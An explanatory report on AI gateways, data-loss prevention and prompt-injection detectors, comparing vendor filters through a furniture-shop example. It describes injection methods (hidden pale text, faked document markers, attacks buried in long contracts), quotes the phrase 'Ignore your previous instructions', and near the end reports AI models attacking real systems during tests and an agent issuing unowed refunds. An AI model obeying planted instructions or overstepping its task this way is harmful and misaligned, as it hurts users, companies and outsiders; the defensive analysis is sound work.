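The paper is not entirely clear about where data inspection happens. Its overview lists inspection between the policy check and the credential, but its more detailed sequence omits it. Inspection happens before the request reaches an outside provider, and only for applications whose data requires it.

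The credential step makes the gateway hard to bypass. Neither the employee nor the assistant ever holds the provider's key, so they can use the company's account with the provider only through the gateway. PayPal's engineers acknowledge that this also makes the gateway an attractive target, because someone who broke into it could gain access to every provider at once.

### Block, redact or pseudonymise

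If PayPal's gateway finds sensitive data, it can block the request, redact the data or pseudonymise it, depending on the application's policy. Pseudonymising means replacing a value with a realistic substitute in the same format, then restoring the original in the answer. Suppose the customer's complaint includes the sentence "I paid with card 4111 1111 1111 1111, and the wardrobe is still at 14 Mill Lane."

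| Action | What the model provider receives | What the employee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | An error message |
| Redact | "I paid with card [CARD NUMBER], and the wardrobe is still at [ADDRESS]." | A summary without the card number and address |
| Pseudonymise | "I paid with card 4012 8888 8888 1881, and the wardrobe is still at 9 Station Road." | A summary with the real card number and address, if the model mentions them |

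Blocking a prompt protects the data best, but it also stops the work. Redaction is fine for a summary but causes problems when the model needs the redacted value. PayPal's engineers give the example of a model that cannot apply an age limit because the gateway has masked the date of birth.

Pseudonymisation works well for conversations and drafts. The model might write that a driver will collect the wardrobe from 9 Station Road, and the gateway would change the address back to the real one, 14 Mill Lane. But pseudonymisation doesn't solve the problem with the age limit, and may make it worse. A substitute date of birth could put a customer on the wrong side of the limit, and the model would answer confidently based on it. If the date were masked instead, the model might at least point out that it was missing.

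Redaction and pseudonymisation suit card numbers and addresses because they have a clear beginning and end. A jailbreak often runs through a whole prompt, so masking a few words may not help. Filters for attacks and harmful content therefore tend to block the text or take a milder action. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues suggest redirecting the user to a safe reply or only alerting an administrator.

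Cloudflare's AI gateway can flag a text, meaning it records the finding but delivers the text unchanged. Amazon's filter has a similar detect mode for testing a policy before it blocks anyone, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

### How much time it takes

PayPal's engineers found that their gateway delayed requests by a median of 4 milliseconds, and 99 out of 100 requests by 11 milliseconds or less. They used a simulated model provider that always took 110 milliseconds, and sent up to about 2,260 requests a second. The delay stayed almost the same when they doubled the load, and no request failed.

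These figures are for the core request path, which the engineers list as authentication, looking up the model, fetching the credential and rewriting the request. Data inspection is not on the list, and the measurement excludes any work on the answer. The simulated users also shared one credential, which the gateway could check from memory. So the benchmark is good evidence that routing all model traffic through one place need not slow it down noticeably, but it doesn't measure the delay that filtering adds. Cloudflare's estimate of up to about a second for its detectors is probably a better guide for filters that use language models.

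Checking answers can take longer still because models write them gradually, and a filter cannot evaluate a sentence until the model finishes it. Chatbots usually stream an answer, showing each piece as the model writes it, so the user may have read most of a sentence before the filter can evaluate it.

Cloudflare's AI gateway avoids this by holding back the whole answer until the model has finished and the DLP check is complete. If the model needs ten seconds to write the summary of the complaint, the employee waits at least ten seconds to see any of it. When speed matters, Cloudflare suggests checking only the prompts, but this leaves the answers unchecked.

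Amazon's filter works in smaller steps. By default, it checks each part of the answer before releasing it, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives the standard interval as 50 characters, so a 300-word answer of about 1,800 characters would need around 36 checks. Kong makes an AI gateway that can call Amazon's filter, and its documentation, *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, explains that smaller parts let the filter reject a bad answer sooner but require more checks.

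Small parts also give the detector less context. If one part ends halfway through a card number, a filter that checks each part separately might miss the number. A gateway that pseudonymises data has to hold back some text in case a substitute address continues in the next part.

Amazon also offers an asynchronous mode, which sends the text to the user immediately and checks it in the background. This removes most of the delay, but the user may see harmful text before the filter catches it. The application can then delete the text from the screen, though this does little to protect confidential information, such as a colleague's salary, that the user has already read.

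To save time and money, Cloudflare's AI gateway can store an answer and reuse it for an identical request. It does not check the stored answer again, so if an administrator tightens the DLP policy, the gateway may keep delivering an answer that the new policy forbids until the stored copy expires.

### When a check stops working

Any part of a filter can break, so the company has to decide in advance what should happen to requests when it does. A system fails closed if it rejects requests it cannot check, and fails open if it lets them through.

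PayPal's access and data checks fail closed, so if the gateway cannot finish inspecting a prompt for sensitive data, it does not send the prompt. PayPal's engineers argue that a rule that silently lapses during an outage "is not a rule". The gateway's telemetry, such as request counts and response times, fails open, which means prompts still go through when telemetry stops working. A gap in these records does little harm, and it would make no sense to stop 12,000 developers from working because of one.

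Records of individual requests matter more, because finance teams use them for billing and investigators may need them after a leak. PayPal first kept these records in a temporary queue, which lost some without warning when it was full or when a user disconnected. The proxy now writes them to its access log, including those for rejected and interrupted requests.

The downside of failing closed is that every application depends on the filter. If the furniture shop's only detector crashed, its chatbot, coding assistant and refund agent would all stop, even though their models still worked. Microsoft's web filter could cause a similar problem without breaking, because it blocked further requests once it reached its scanning limit. API7's AI gateway lets the administrator choose whether each filter fails open or closed.

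PolicyGuard also fails closed, which seems right for any application that handles card numbers. The choice is harder for an assistant in a hospital, where staff may urgently need an answer.

### Purview DLP for Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works in Word, Excel, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. To answer a question, it can search the web and the employee's files and emails, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It uses the employee's permissions, so it can find only what the employee could already open. Purview's DLP rules can restrict it further. Because Purview works inside the same platform, these rules can cover both the prompt and the material Copilot retrieves.

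One type of rule checks the prompt. The administrator chooses the kinds of sensitive data to look for, such as card numbers, or adds a new one, such as the code name of a planned merger. If an employee's prompt contains a match, Copilot does not answer, and it does not search the company's data or the web, according to Microsoft. The employee sees a message saying that company policy prevents the request, and administrators receive an alert. A milder version blocks only the web search, so Copilot can still answer from the company's data.

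Office 365 IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025) dates the first preview of the prompt rule to November 2025, and Microsoft has since announced its general availability. Microsoft also supplies a ready-made policy that starts in simulation mode.

Purview checks only the text typed or pasted into the prompt. In the furniture shop, the prompt rule would therefore stop an employee who pasted the complaint and its card number into Copilot, but not one who uploaded the complaint as a file.

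Another type of rule uses sensitivity labels. If an administrator excludes everything labelled "Highly Confidential", Copilot does not use the content of those files and emails in its answers. Microsoft says Copilot may still list them among its sources, so an employee may learn that a relevant document exists and can open it if they have permission. In Microsoft's example, a company lets Copilot summarise merger documents only for the staff working on the merger.

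The label rule covers files in Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive storage services and emails sent since the start of 2025, but not calendar invitations. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Purview checks the label when the employee opens the file, so if someone adds a label during editing, the rule does not apply until someone reopens the file.

In June 2026, Microsoft began previewing a rule that stops Copilot from using emails from outside the organisation. In its documentation, Microsoft says the rule helps organisations "reduce the risk of prompt injection and untrusted data influence", and gives the example of a company worried about instructions hidden in external emails.

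The email rule is the clearest case of DLP and LLM filtering merging, because it uses DLP policy settings to keep an outsider's text from reaching the model, whether or not the text is sensitive.

The email rule also works differently from the other injection filters described here. Purview compares the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, with the organisation's own domains and ignores the body of the email, so an attacker cannot get past the rule by rewording the attack. The rule would keep the hidden line about the refund away from Copilot, but it would also keep out the rest of the complaint, so the employee could not get a summary. If a colleague forwarded the complaint, the hidden line would presumably get through, because the forwarded message would come from inside the shop.

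Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test of the rule with a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could not find it. The rule also applies to old emails, so employees may get a different answer to a question they have asked before. Emails from sister companies can count as external, even if the companies have linked their Microsoft systems.

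Office 365 IT Pros considers the rule sensible but suggests that organisations relying on outside email could limit it to likely targets such as executives. For the furniture shop, that would leave the customer service team unprotected, even though its job is to read emails from strangers. The rule is off by default. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) says general availability will begin in June 2027, postponed from January.

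## How does a detector decide that text is sensitive, harmful or an attack?

Microsoft's rule for external emails checks only the sender's address, but most detectors have to work from the text itself. The simplest ones are predictable and need little computing power, although they can find only text that has a recognisable form or matches a known record.

### Card numbers and the Luhn check

Card numbers are easy to detect because they contain their own error check. Card issuers choose the last digit so that the whole number passes the Luhn check, a piece of arithmetic meant to catch typing mistakes. It works like this for 4111 1111 1111 1111, a standard test number:

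1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. This turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s.
2. If doubling gives a two-digit result, add its digits together. A 7 would become 14 and then 5, but this number has no such case.
3. Add everything up. The doubled digits come to 8 + 14 = 22, and the other eight 1s bring the total to 30.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10, so this one passes.

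Changing any single digit of a valid number makes it fail the check. About one in ten random numbers passes, so the check rules out most, but not all, of the order and parcel numbers that look like card numbers.

DLP rules therefore also check the surrounding words. The rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number* matches 14 to 19 digits that fit a major card brand and pass the Luhn check. A match on its own gets a confidence of 65, which rises to 85 if an expiry date or a keyword such as "Visa" or "security code" appears within 300 characters. These values are fixed labels in the rule and don't mean that 85% of such matches are real card numbers. Microsoft's *Create a custom sensitive information type using PowerShell* suggests blocking high-confidence matches and only sending a notification for the others.

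The furniture shop's customer wrote "I paid with card 4111 1111 1111 1111". If this were a real card number, her sentence would score only 65, because the keyword list includes "card number" and "credit card" but not "card" alone. The list also includes "reference number", so a parcel number that looked like a card number and passed the check could score 85. Microsoft's rule ignores numbers reserved for testing, presumably including this one, so an administrator who tests the rule with it may wrongly think the rule is broken.

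### Records and documents the company already has

Exact matching can check whether a card number belongs to one of the shop's customers, whereas a pattern rule can only find text that looks like a card number. The shop exports its customer table, and the software puts every value into a standard format, for example by removing spaces. It then computes a hash of each value, a fixed-length string that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and stores only the hashes. When an employee sends a prompt, the software hashes any possible card numbers in the same way and looks for them among the stored hashes.

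Hashing alone doesn't protect card numbers well, because there are too few of them. If a thief knows a card's first six digits, which identify the issuer, and can calculate the last one, only nine digits are left to guess. A computer can quickly hash all billion possibilities, so the software should mix a secret value into every hash.

Exact matching also works for data without a distinctive form. Matching a surname like Baker alone would cause constant false alarms, but a rule can require a surname and a customer number from the same row of the table. The shop has to keep the table up to date, or the rule will miss new customers.

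Document fingerprints let a detector recognize text copied from a known document. In one common method, the software hashes every overlapping sequence of, say, five words. A 1,000-word supplier contract has 996 such sequences. If an employee pastes 200 consecutive words of it into a chatbot, all 196 sequences in the pasted text match, but they make up only about 20% of the contract's sequences. Whether the rule fires depends on which of these shares it measures. Changing one word breaks at most five sequences, so light editing leaves most of the fingerprint intact, but a thorough paraphrase destroys it.

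Neither method would have caught Samsung's meeting notes, because nobody had registered them. For new documents, Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* lists machine learning as an alternative to patterns and manual labelling. A classifier can learn from examples what contracts, source code or minutes usually look like. Other models label individual words by their context, so that "14 Mill Lane" counts as personal data in a delivery address but not in a news item about roadworks. Such models can recognise a document that nobody has registered, but their answers are estimates, and an administrator can't trace a mistake to a specific rule.

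### Small classifiers for attacks and harmful content

Many prompt-injection detectors are small encoder models. An encoder is a language model that converts a text into numbers for another program to use, instead of writing a reply. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* describes two detectors of this type, built on encoders with 86 million and 22 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They process a prompt in four steps:

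1. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attackers sometimes insert spaces into a word to disguise it, and Meta modified the tokeniser to resist this.
2. The encoder turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts them according to the other tokens. "Ignore" therefore gets different numbers in "ignore the scratch on the door" and "ignore your instructions". It can process up to 512 tokens at once, or very roughly 380 English words.
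3. A final layer produces one number for "benign" (*b*) and one for "malicious" (*m*). A standard formula, e^*m* / (e^*m* + e^*b*), converts them into a score between 0 and 1. If *m* is 2 and *b* is 0, the score is 0.88.
4. The filter compares the score with its threshold.

In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a prompt that begins "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000.

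A score of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean an 88% chance of an attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier research showing that neural networks tend to be overconfident. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore a convention, and the company has to measure how many false alarms that threshold causes on its own traffic.

For Prompt Guard 2, Meta counts a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The previous version also had a label for embedded text that might make a model follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". In the furniture shop example, the hidden line in the complaint politely tells AI assistants to mention a promised refund but doesn't tell them to ignore anything, so Prompt Guard 2 could give it a low score and still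 be working as Meta intended.

Protect AI's classifier, which the archived toolkit LLM Guard used, has a different scope. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* says the classifier detects prompt injection in English but not jailbreaks. It also advises against using the classifier on system prompts, the operator's instructions to the model, because it wrongly flags them as attacks. These errors are understandable because a system prompt is full of orders to an AI. An administrator who sees "prompt attack detection" in two products should therefore check what each vendor counts as an attack.

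Classifiers for harmful content can work in the same way, usually with a score for each category, such as violence or hate. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers traditionally train them on thousands of examples that people have labeled using a written policy. The classifier learns to imitate the labels but is not given the policy itself.

### Language models as judges

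A language model acting as judge receives the policy along with the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* describes a model that can use either NVIDIA's standard harm categories or a customer's own policy. With a custom policy, the model can write out its reasoning before it labels the prompt and the response as safe or unsafe.

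The furniture shop could write a policy saying that customers may ask for refunds, but text in a customer's message must not tell the assistant what to say about the shop's promises. A judge could apply this policy to the complaint without any training examples. If the shop later wanted to allow some instructions, such as "please reply in French", it could add a sentence to the policy.

The judge can also receive information from outside the text, such as the user's request. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, built judges for tool outputs by giving two general-purpose language models the user's request and the data that a tool had returned. The prompt told each model to answer "Yes" if the data contained text meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for, and "No" otherwise. Liu then calculated a score by dividing the probability that the model's answer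 would begin with "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" had a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A filter can compare this score with a threshold.

A judge's verdict depends heavily on its prompt. Liu's prompt asked about actions and tasks, and one of the two judges caught only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. The refund line in the complaint is an injection of this type. Liu didn't try other prompts, so the judge might have caught more of these injections with a better one.

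Long policies are also hard to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which rules a conversation broke, using policies of about 20 rules each. The best model listed exactly the right rules in 54% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35% when some rules created exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions. This is a harder test than deciding whether to block a prompt, because a judge can miss one broken rule and still block the prompt for another. But exceptions are common in company policies, so an administrator can't assume that a judge will apply a clause correctly just because it is clearly written.

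An LLM judge also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to give it instructions. Collecting training examples can still be worthwhile, since OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform its judge model, gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Long texts

A contract or a web page can exceed a 512-token limit. The sample code for Protect AI's classifier cuts off any text past the limit, so an attacker could put the injection there. Meta recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel. F5's *Prompt Guard* describes an AI gateway that uses overlapping segments, so an instruction cut off at the end of one segment may be complete in the next.

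Splitting a text into segments gives the detector more chances to flag it by mistake. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested detectors on legal contracts and counted a contract as flagged if any segment scored above the threshold. Their contracts had a median of 13 segments. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of segments, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 12% of 13-segment contracts (1 − 0.99^13).

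Even within one segment, surrounding harmless text can hide an attack from a detector. Heimann and colleagues found that the first version of Protect AI's classifier recognised three out of four chat-style attacks on their own. When they inserted those three into contracts, it flagged only 2% of the contracts. Shorter segments might help, but they would also remove context that the detector may need.

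Some judges can process much longer texts. NVIDIA's model accepts up to 128,000 tokens, which is enough for most contracts. Developers may still limit the length to save money or time. Liu's judges received only the first 6,000 characters of a tool output.

### Other languages

The Luhn check works in any language, but keyword matching works only in the languages the keyword list covers. Microsoft's list includes German, French, Spanish and Japanese terms, but not the Polish "karta kredytowa". A card number in a Polish customer's message would therefore get the lower confidence level unless the message also included something like "Visa" or an expiry date.

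The languages a classifier can handle depend partly on its training data. Protect AI's model handles only English. Meta trained the larger Prompt Guard 2 on attacks in several languages and tested both versions in eight. The smaller version does worse outside English because its encoder has no multilingual edition. NVIDIA lists 12 languages for its judge. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the models' results on exam questions in 14 languages. The models understood most of these languages well, but the tests did not measure how well they apply a policy in them.

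### Speed and cost

Pattern rules and hash lookups take little computing power. Small classifiers need more, but still not much. On a data-centre GPU, Meta measured 19 milliseconds per 512-token segment for the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model and 92 for the larger. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* reports average delays from 8 to 421 milliseconds for a short input, depending on the server and software. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists a price of $0.03 per million tokens, so checking 10,000 prompts of about 900 words each would cost roughly 36 cents.

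Judges are much larger than encoders. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the bigger of OpenAI's two judges has 117 billion parameters. It uses about 5.1 billion of them at a time, which is over 200 times the total in the smaller Prompt Guard 2 encoder. *LPG* (2026) found that judges that write out their reasoning run more than ten times slower than other detectors, which is too slow for checking live conversations. OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning in some recent launches. Few companies would want to use that much computing power to check every prompt.

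Several developers are trying to make policy-following models faster. *LPG* replaces most of the written reasoning with a short internal computation. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that picks the relevant section from a tree of policies, then classifies the text using only that section, which takes 240 milliseconds on average.

A company can also run a cheap detector on everything and send only suspicious texts to an expensive one. OpenAI does this for topics such as biology and self-harm. Heimann and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check contracts and had the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 review whatever Haiku flagged. This cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. The second detector can only correct false alarms, because it never receives an attack that the first one missed. The first detector therefore needs a low threshold for flagging text.

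### One prompt through three detectors

Suppose an employee of the furniture shop writes to the company's assistant: "Draft a reply to this customer. She wants the refund on card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, expiry 09/28. The delivery firm's rules for damage claims are below." The employee then pastes in a 900-word web page from the delivery firm. Near the end, the page contains an instruction, in text too pale to notice, for AI assistants to say that claims close after 24 hours, although the real limit is 14 days.

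If the card number were real, the detectors might return the results in this table. The classifier's and judge's scores are invented.

| Detector | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | The digits and nearby words | Card number, confidence 85 |
| Small classifier | The prompt in three segments | 0.02, 0.03 and 0.31 |
| Judge | The whole prompt and the shop's written policy | Injection, 0.92 |

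The pattern rule gives the higher confidence because of the words "card number" and the expiry date, but it doesn't flag anything on the web page. The classifier raises the last segment's score only slightly because the instruction is polite and surrounded by ordinary text about deliveries. The judge can compare the instruction with the employee's request, and the employee didn't ask for the reply to follow a message addressed to AI assistants.

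The shop now needs one action. Averaging the results wouldn't make sense because they are on different scales. Cloudflare's scale even runs in the opposite direction, from 1 for a very likely injection to 99 for a harmless prompt, according to Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*. Filters therefore usually combine results through rules. The shop's policy might be:

1. If the card-number confidence is 85, redact the number.
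2. If the classifier's highest score is 0.5 or more, block the prompt.
3. If that score is between 0.2 and 0.5, run the judge, and block the prompt if the judge's score is 0.8 or more.
4. If several rules apply, take the strictest action.

The first rule would redact the card number. The second doesn't apply. The score of 0.31 triggers the third, which runs the judge, and the judge's score of 0.92 leads to a block. Blocking is stricter than redacting, so the filter blocks the prompt. If the shop had set the lower limit in the third rule at 0.4 to save money, the judge would never have run. The filter would have redacted the card number and sent the injection to the assistant.

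The employee also needs to know which part caused the problem, since the fix is to remove the web page. *Lakera Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a filter that returns one answer for the whole message and a breakdown by detector.

A rule can also require two signs at once. One of Cloudflare's example rules blocks a prompt if its injection score is below 40 and it contains personal data. Cloudflare says such combinations reduce false positives, and this must be true. If one detector wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts and another 2%, a rule that requires both signs can wrongly flag at most 2%, while a rule that requires only one can wrongly flag up to 5%. But requiring both lets through any attack that shows only one. Cloudflare's rule would miss the delivery firm's hidden line if the employee had left out the customer's details.

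### Recognising form and judging intent

A card number has the same form no matter who writes it. Whether sending it is a leak depends on the destination, and the filter usually has that information.

An injection can use the same words as a normal request. "Send the customer list to Dana" is a normal request if a shop's manager types it, and an attack if it appears in a stranger's email. A detector that receives only the words has to give both the same score, no matter how much it is trained. To tell them apart, it also needs information about who wrote the text and what the user asked for.

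Heimann and colleagues at the contract review company Ivo AI tested how much detectors rely on wording. They combined six instructions to AI reviewers with different phrasings to make 504 sentences. Five instructions were harmful, such as leaving a topic out of the summary, and the sixth asked only for the contract's date. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave the plain sentences an average score of 0.04, and adding "Ignore all previous instructions" raised it by 0.90. But it flagged the harmful instructions and the harmless one at almost the same rate. This fits Meta's definition of an attack, but it is of little use to a lawyer. Two Claude models, prompted to consider whom an instruction addressed and what it would do, flagged the harmful instructions over 94 percentage points more often than the harmless one.

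Detectors can also mistake ordinary text for an attack because of its form. Liu found that PIGuard, a popular classifier, gave a score of 1.00 to a tool output that read "Password updated." Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag identifying the source of a text. In one set of customer service tasks, it wrongly flagged 86% of harmless tool outputs when given a general tag, but only 4% when given the correct one. Adding the user's request made its results worse, perhaps because its developers hadn't documented that use.

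A filter often doesn't receive information about who wrote each part of a prompt. When an employee pastes a web page into a prompt, the application sends the request and the page as one message from the employee. The filter has to infer where the employee's words end, and an attacker can exploit this by ending the page with a sentence that sounds like the employee. One attack used by Heimann and colleagues imitates the markers that an application puts around a document, so that the text after them looks like a new instruction.

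The distinction between form and intent only roughly matches the one between DLP and LLM filters, because DLP also has to handle texts like Samsung's meeting notes. Some harmful content, such as a slur, is easy to spot by its form, but a detector needs context to tell a threat from exasperation.

Some manipulative text doesn't contain an instruction. If the hidden line in the complaint had said "The shop agreed to a full refund on Tuesday", the assistant might still have put it in the summary as a fact. Customers often write sentences like this, and many are true, so someone would have to check the shop's records to find out whether this one is.

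## Which threats do the products address, and do those threats belong together?

Vendors often use one product page to advertise protection against data leaks, prompt injection, jailbreaks and misbehaving agents. These threats can come from different people, or from the model itself.

| Source of harm | What is at stake | What the person or model can do | Who is harmed | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
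| Careless employee | Confidential and personal data | Paste or upload anything the job gives access to | The company and the people in the data | Data leaves the company |
| Malicious insider | The same data, chosen for its value | The same, and also plan ahead, disguise the data and switch channels | The company and the people in the data | Data leaves the company by a route the insider picks |
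| Outsider who plants instructions | The assistant's answers and actions, and any data it can reach | Write text that the assistant will read | The user, the company and sometimes its customers | An instruction enters the company, and data may leave |
| User who seeks forbidden output | The operator's rules and other people's safety | Send prompts and keep rewording them | Often people who never used the product | The answer passes from the model to the user |
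| Model that oversteps | Whatever systems and records the agent can change | Use its tools and logins | The user, the company or outsiders | Sometimes none |

### Employees and insiders

A careless employee and a malicious insider can send the same text. One person at the furniture shop might paste the customer list into a chatbot to make address labels, while another might paste it into a private chatbot account to take it to a competitor. A DLP rule would treat both uploads the same way, and blocking would stop both. Afterward, the first employee will probably ask for an approved tool, but the insider has learned which channel the company monitors and can photograph the screen instead.

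Assistants that search company files also help insiders gather data faster. An insider who wants the terms of every supplier contract no longer has to open folders one by one, because an assistant like Copilot can summarise all the contracts that person has permission to read. The data doesn't cross a boundary until the insider takes the summary out of the company.

### Outsiders and users

An outsider can plant instructions without having an account with the company. The customer who hid the line about the refund only had to email the shop, as the shop wants customers to do.

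The damage depends largely on what the assistant can do. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database software company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that a manipulated chatbot can produce an embarrassing answer, while a manipulated agent can take harmful action. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that an injection stored in an assistant's memory can also affect every later conversation that draws on it. A colleague who asks about the shop's refunds next week could get an answer based on the customer's hidden line.

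A user attempting a jailbreak can read each answer and try again, while someone who hides an instruction in an email may never find out whether it worked. The victims of a jailbreak are often outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and influence campaigns.

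On a smaller scale, a visitor could get the furniture shop's website chatbot to write fake messages from a bank. The main victims would be the recipients. The shop would lose no data, although it would pay for the model usage and might face questions from journalists. If an employee used the chatbot to write crude jokes for private amusement, it would be hard to identify a victim.

### Harm that starts with the model

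An agent can cause harm even if nobody attacks it. Suppose a shop asks its refund agent to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday, and the agent refunds everyone, including customers who weren't owed anything. The request was legitimate, and the agent used its own login. The complaints contained no hidden instructions, so an injection detector would have been right to flag nothing.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts...* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

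Anthropic called the actions misaligned, but said the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide what they did. The misleading setup explains only part of the behaviour, since Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real.

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack. The company also checked its recent internal tests of unreleased models on cybersecurity and other subjects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models used various misconfigurations in the test environments, but that none of these cases compromised outside systems.

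A filter can help here if it checks actions. After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The furniture shop would need a different check, because its agent normally issues refunds and only the shop's records would show that a particular customer was owed nothing.

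Models also cause harm through plain mistakes. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant stays within its permissions and does what someone asked, but reports a serious flaw that does not exist. An engineer then spends three hours looking for it.

### The OWASP Top 10 for 2026

Vendors often use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications to explain what their filters cover. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, released the third version of the list on 4 August 2026.

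| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | An application exposes confidential or personal data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | A model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | An outside model, dataset or software component is faulty or malicious |
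| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone tampers with the data that shapes a model's behaviour |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests use up too much computing power or money |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A convincing wrong answer leads to a bad decision or action |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | Outsiders discover the operator's instructions or other hidden text |
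| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Attackers exploit the index that a model uses to search documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses a model's output without checking it |

Earlier versions relied on expert judgement alone. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that for this one it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Classifiers then sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single unusual year of data to override the vote.

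Some of the people and companies behind the list sell security products. Wilson also works for the security company Exabeam, and in September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced F5, which sells an LLM filter, as a new sponsor. But the list's main advice is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to limit the damage it can then do. That advice doesn't particularly favour companies that sell filters.

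The ten entries are different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a weakness in how the system is set up, and sensitive information disclosure is a result. If a hidden line of text got the shop's assistant to email the customer list to a stranger, all three would apply. SC Media also notes that the guidance emphasizes overlapping risks. The ranking is therefore a useful checklist for developers, but a company can't use it to decide which of the people in the first table to worry about most.

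Not everyone agrees with giving excessive agency more prominence as a threat. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that AI systems need a good deal of agency to find and repair their own security gaps. This may be true of a system that maintains software, but a furniture shop's refund agent doesn't need to be able to issue unlimited refunds.

### Why so few injections are on record

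Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti, which sells security testing, goes further and says the low count means the defences are working.

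They may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection, if victims rarely noticed it, or if people recorded injections as something else. Some independent evidence supports the last explanation.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub security advisories (public notices about flaws in open-source software) that mentioned terms related to language models. The standard advisory form has no field for whether a model was involved in the flaw. The researchers took a random sample of 100 from the advisories affecting software used with LLMs and labelled them by hand, using OWASP's 2025 risk categories. They found prompt injection in 18, making it the third most common risk after supply chain problems (44) and excessive agency (20).

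Of those 18 advisories, 13 also involved excessive agency, unsafe handling of the model's output, or both. Five were officially classed as command injection, an old type of flaw in which a computer runs an attacker's text as a command. The official classes alone do not show that the attacks went through a model.

Vulnerability databases are also a poor place to look for many injections, because they mostly record flaws in widely used software, whether or not anyone has exploited them. If the hidden line led the furniture shop to promise a refund by mistake, there would be no software package to fix. If the employee noticed the mistake, they would probably just correct the record, and nobody would report it to a public database.

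New reporting rules may not change this. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. But the law covers products, not how a company deploys an agent, as Constantin explains in *The hardest AI security problems...* (2026). A shop that gave its refund agent too many permissions would not have to report a resulting incident under the Act.

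Even a well-equipped company can miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic's first search for models that had attacked real systems covered 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Those cases were not prompt injections, but most companies searching for injections would have fewer staff and poorer logs.

Practitioners, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom in their vote, but it was near the top of the incident record. One likely reason is that customers can notice a chatbot's false answer and complain about it, but may never learn that a successful injection leaked their data.

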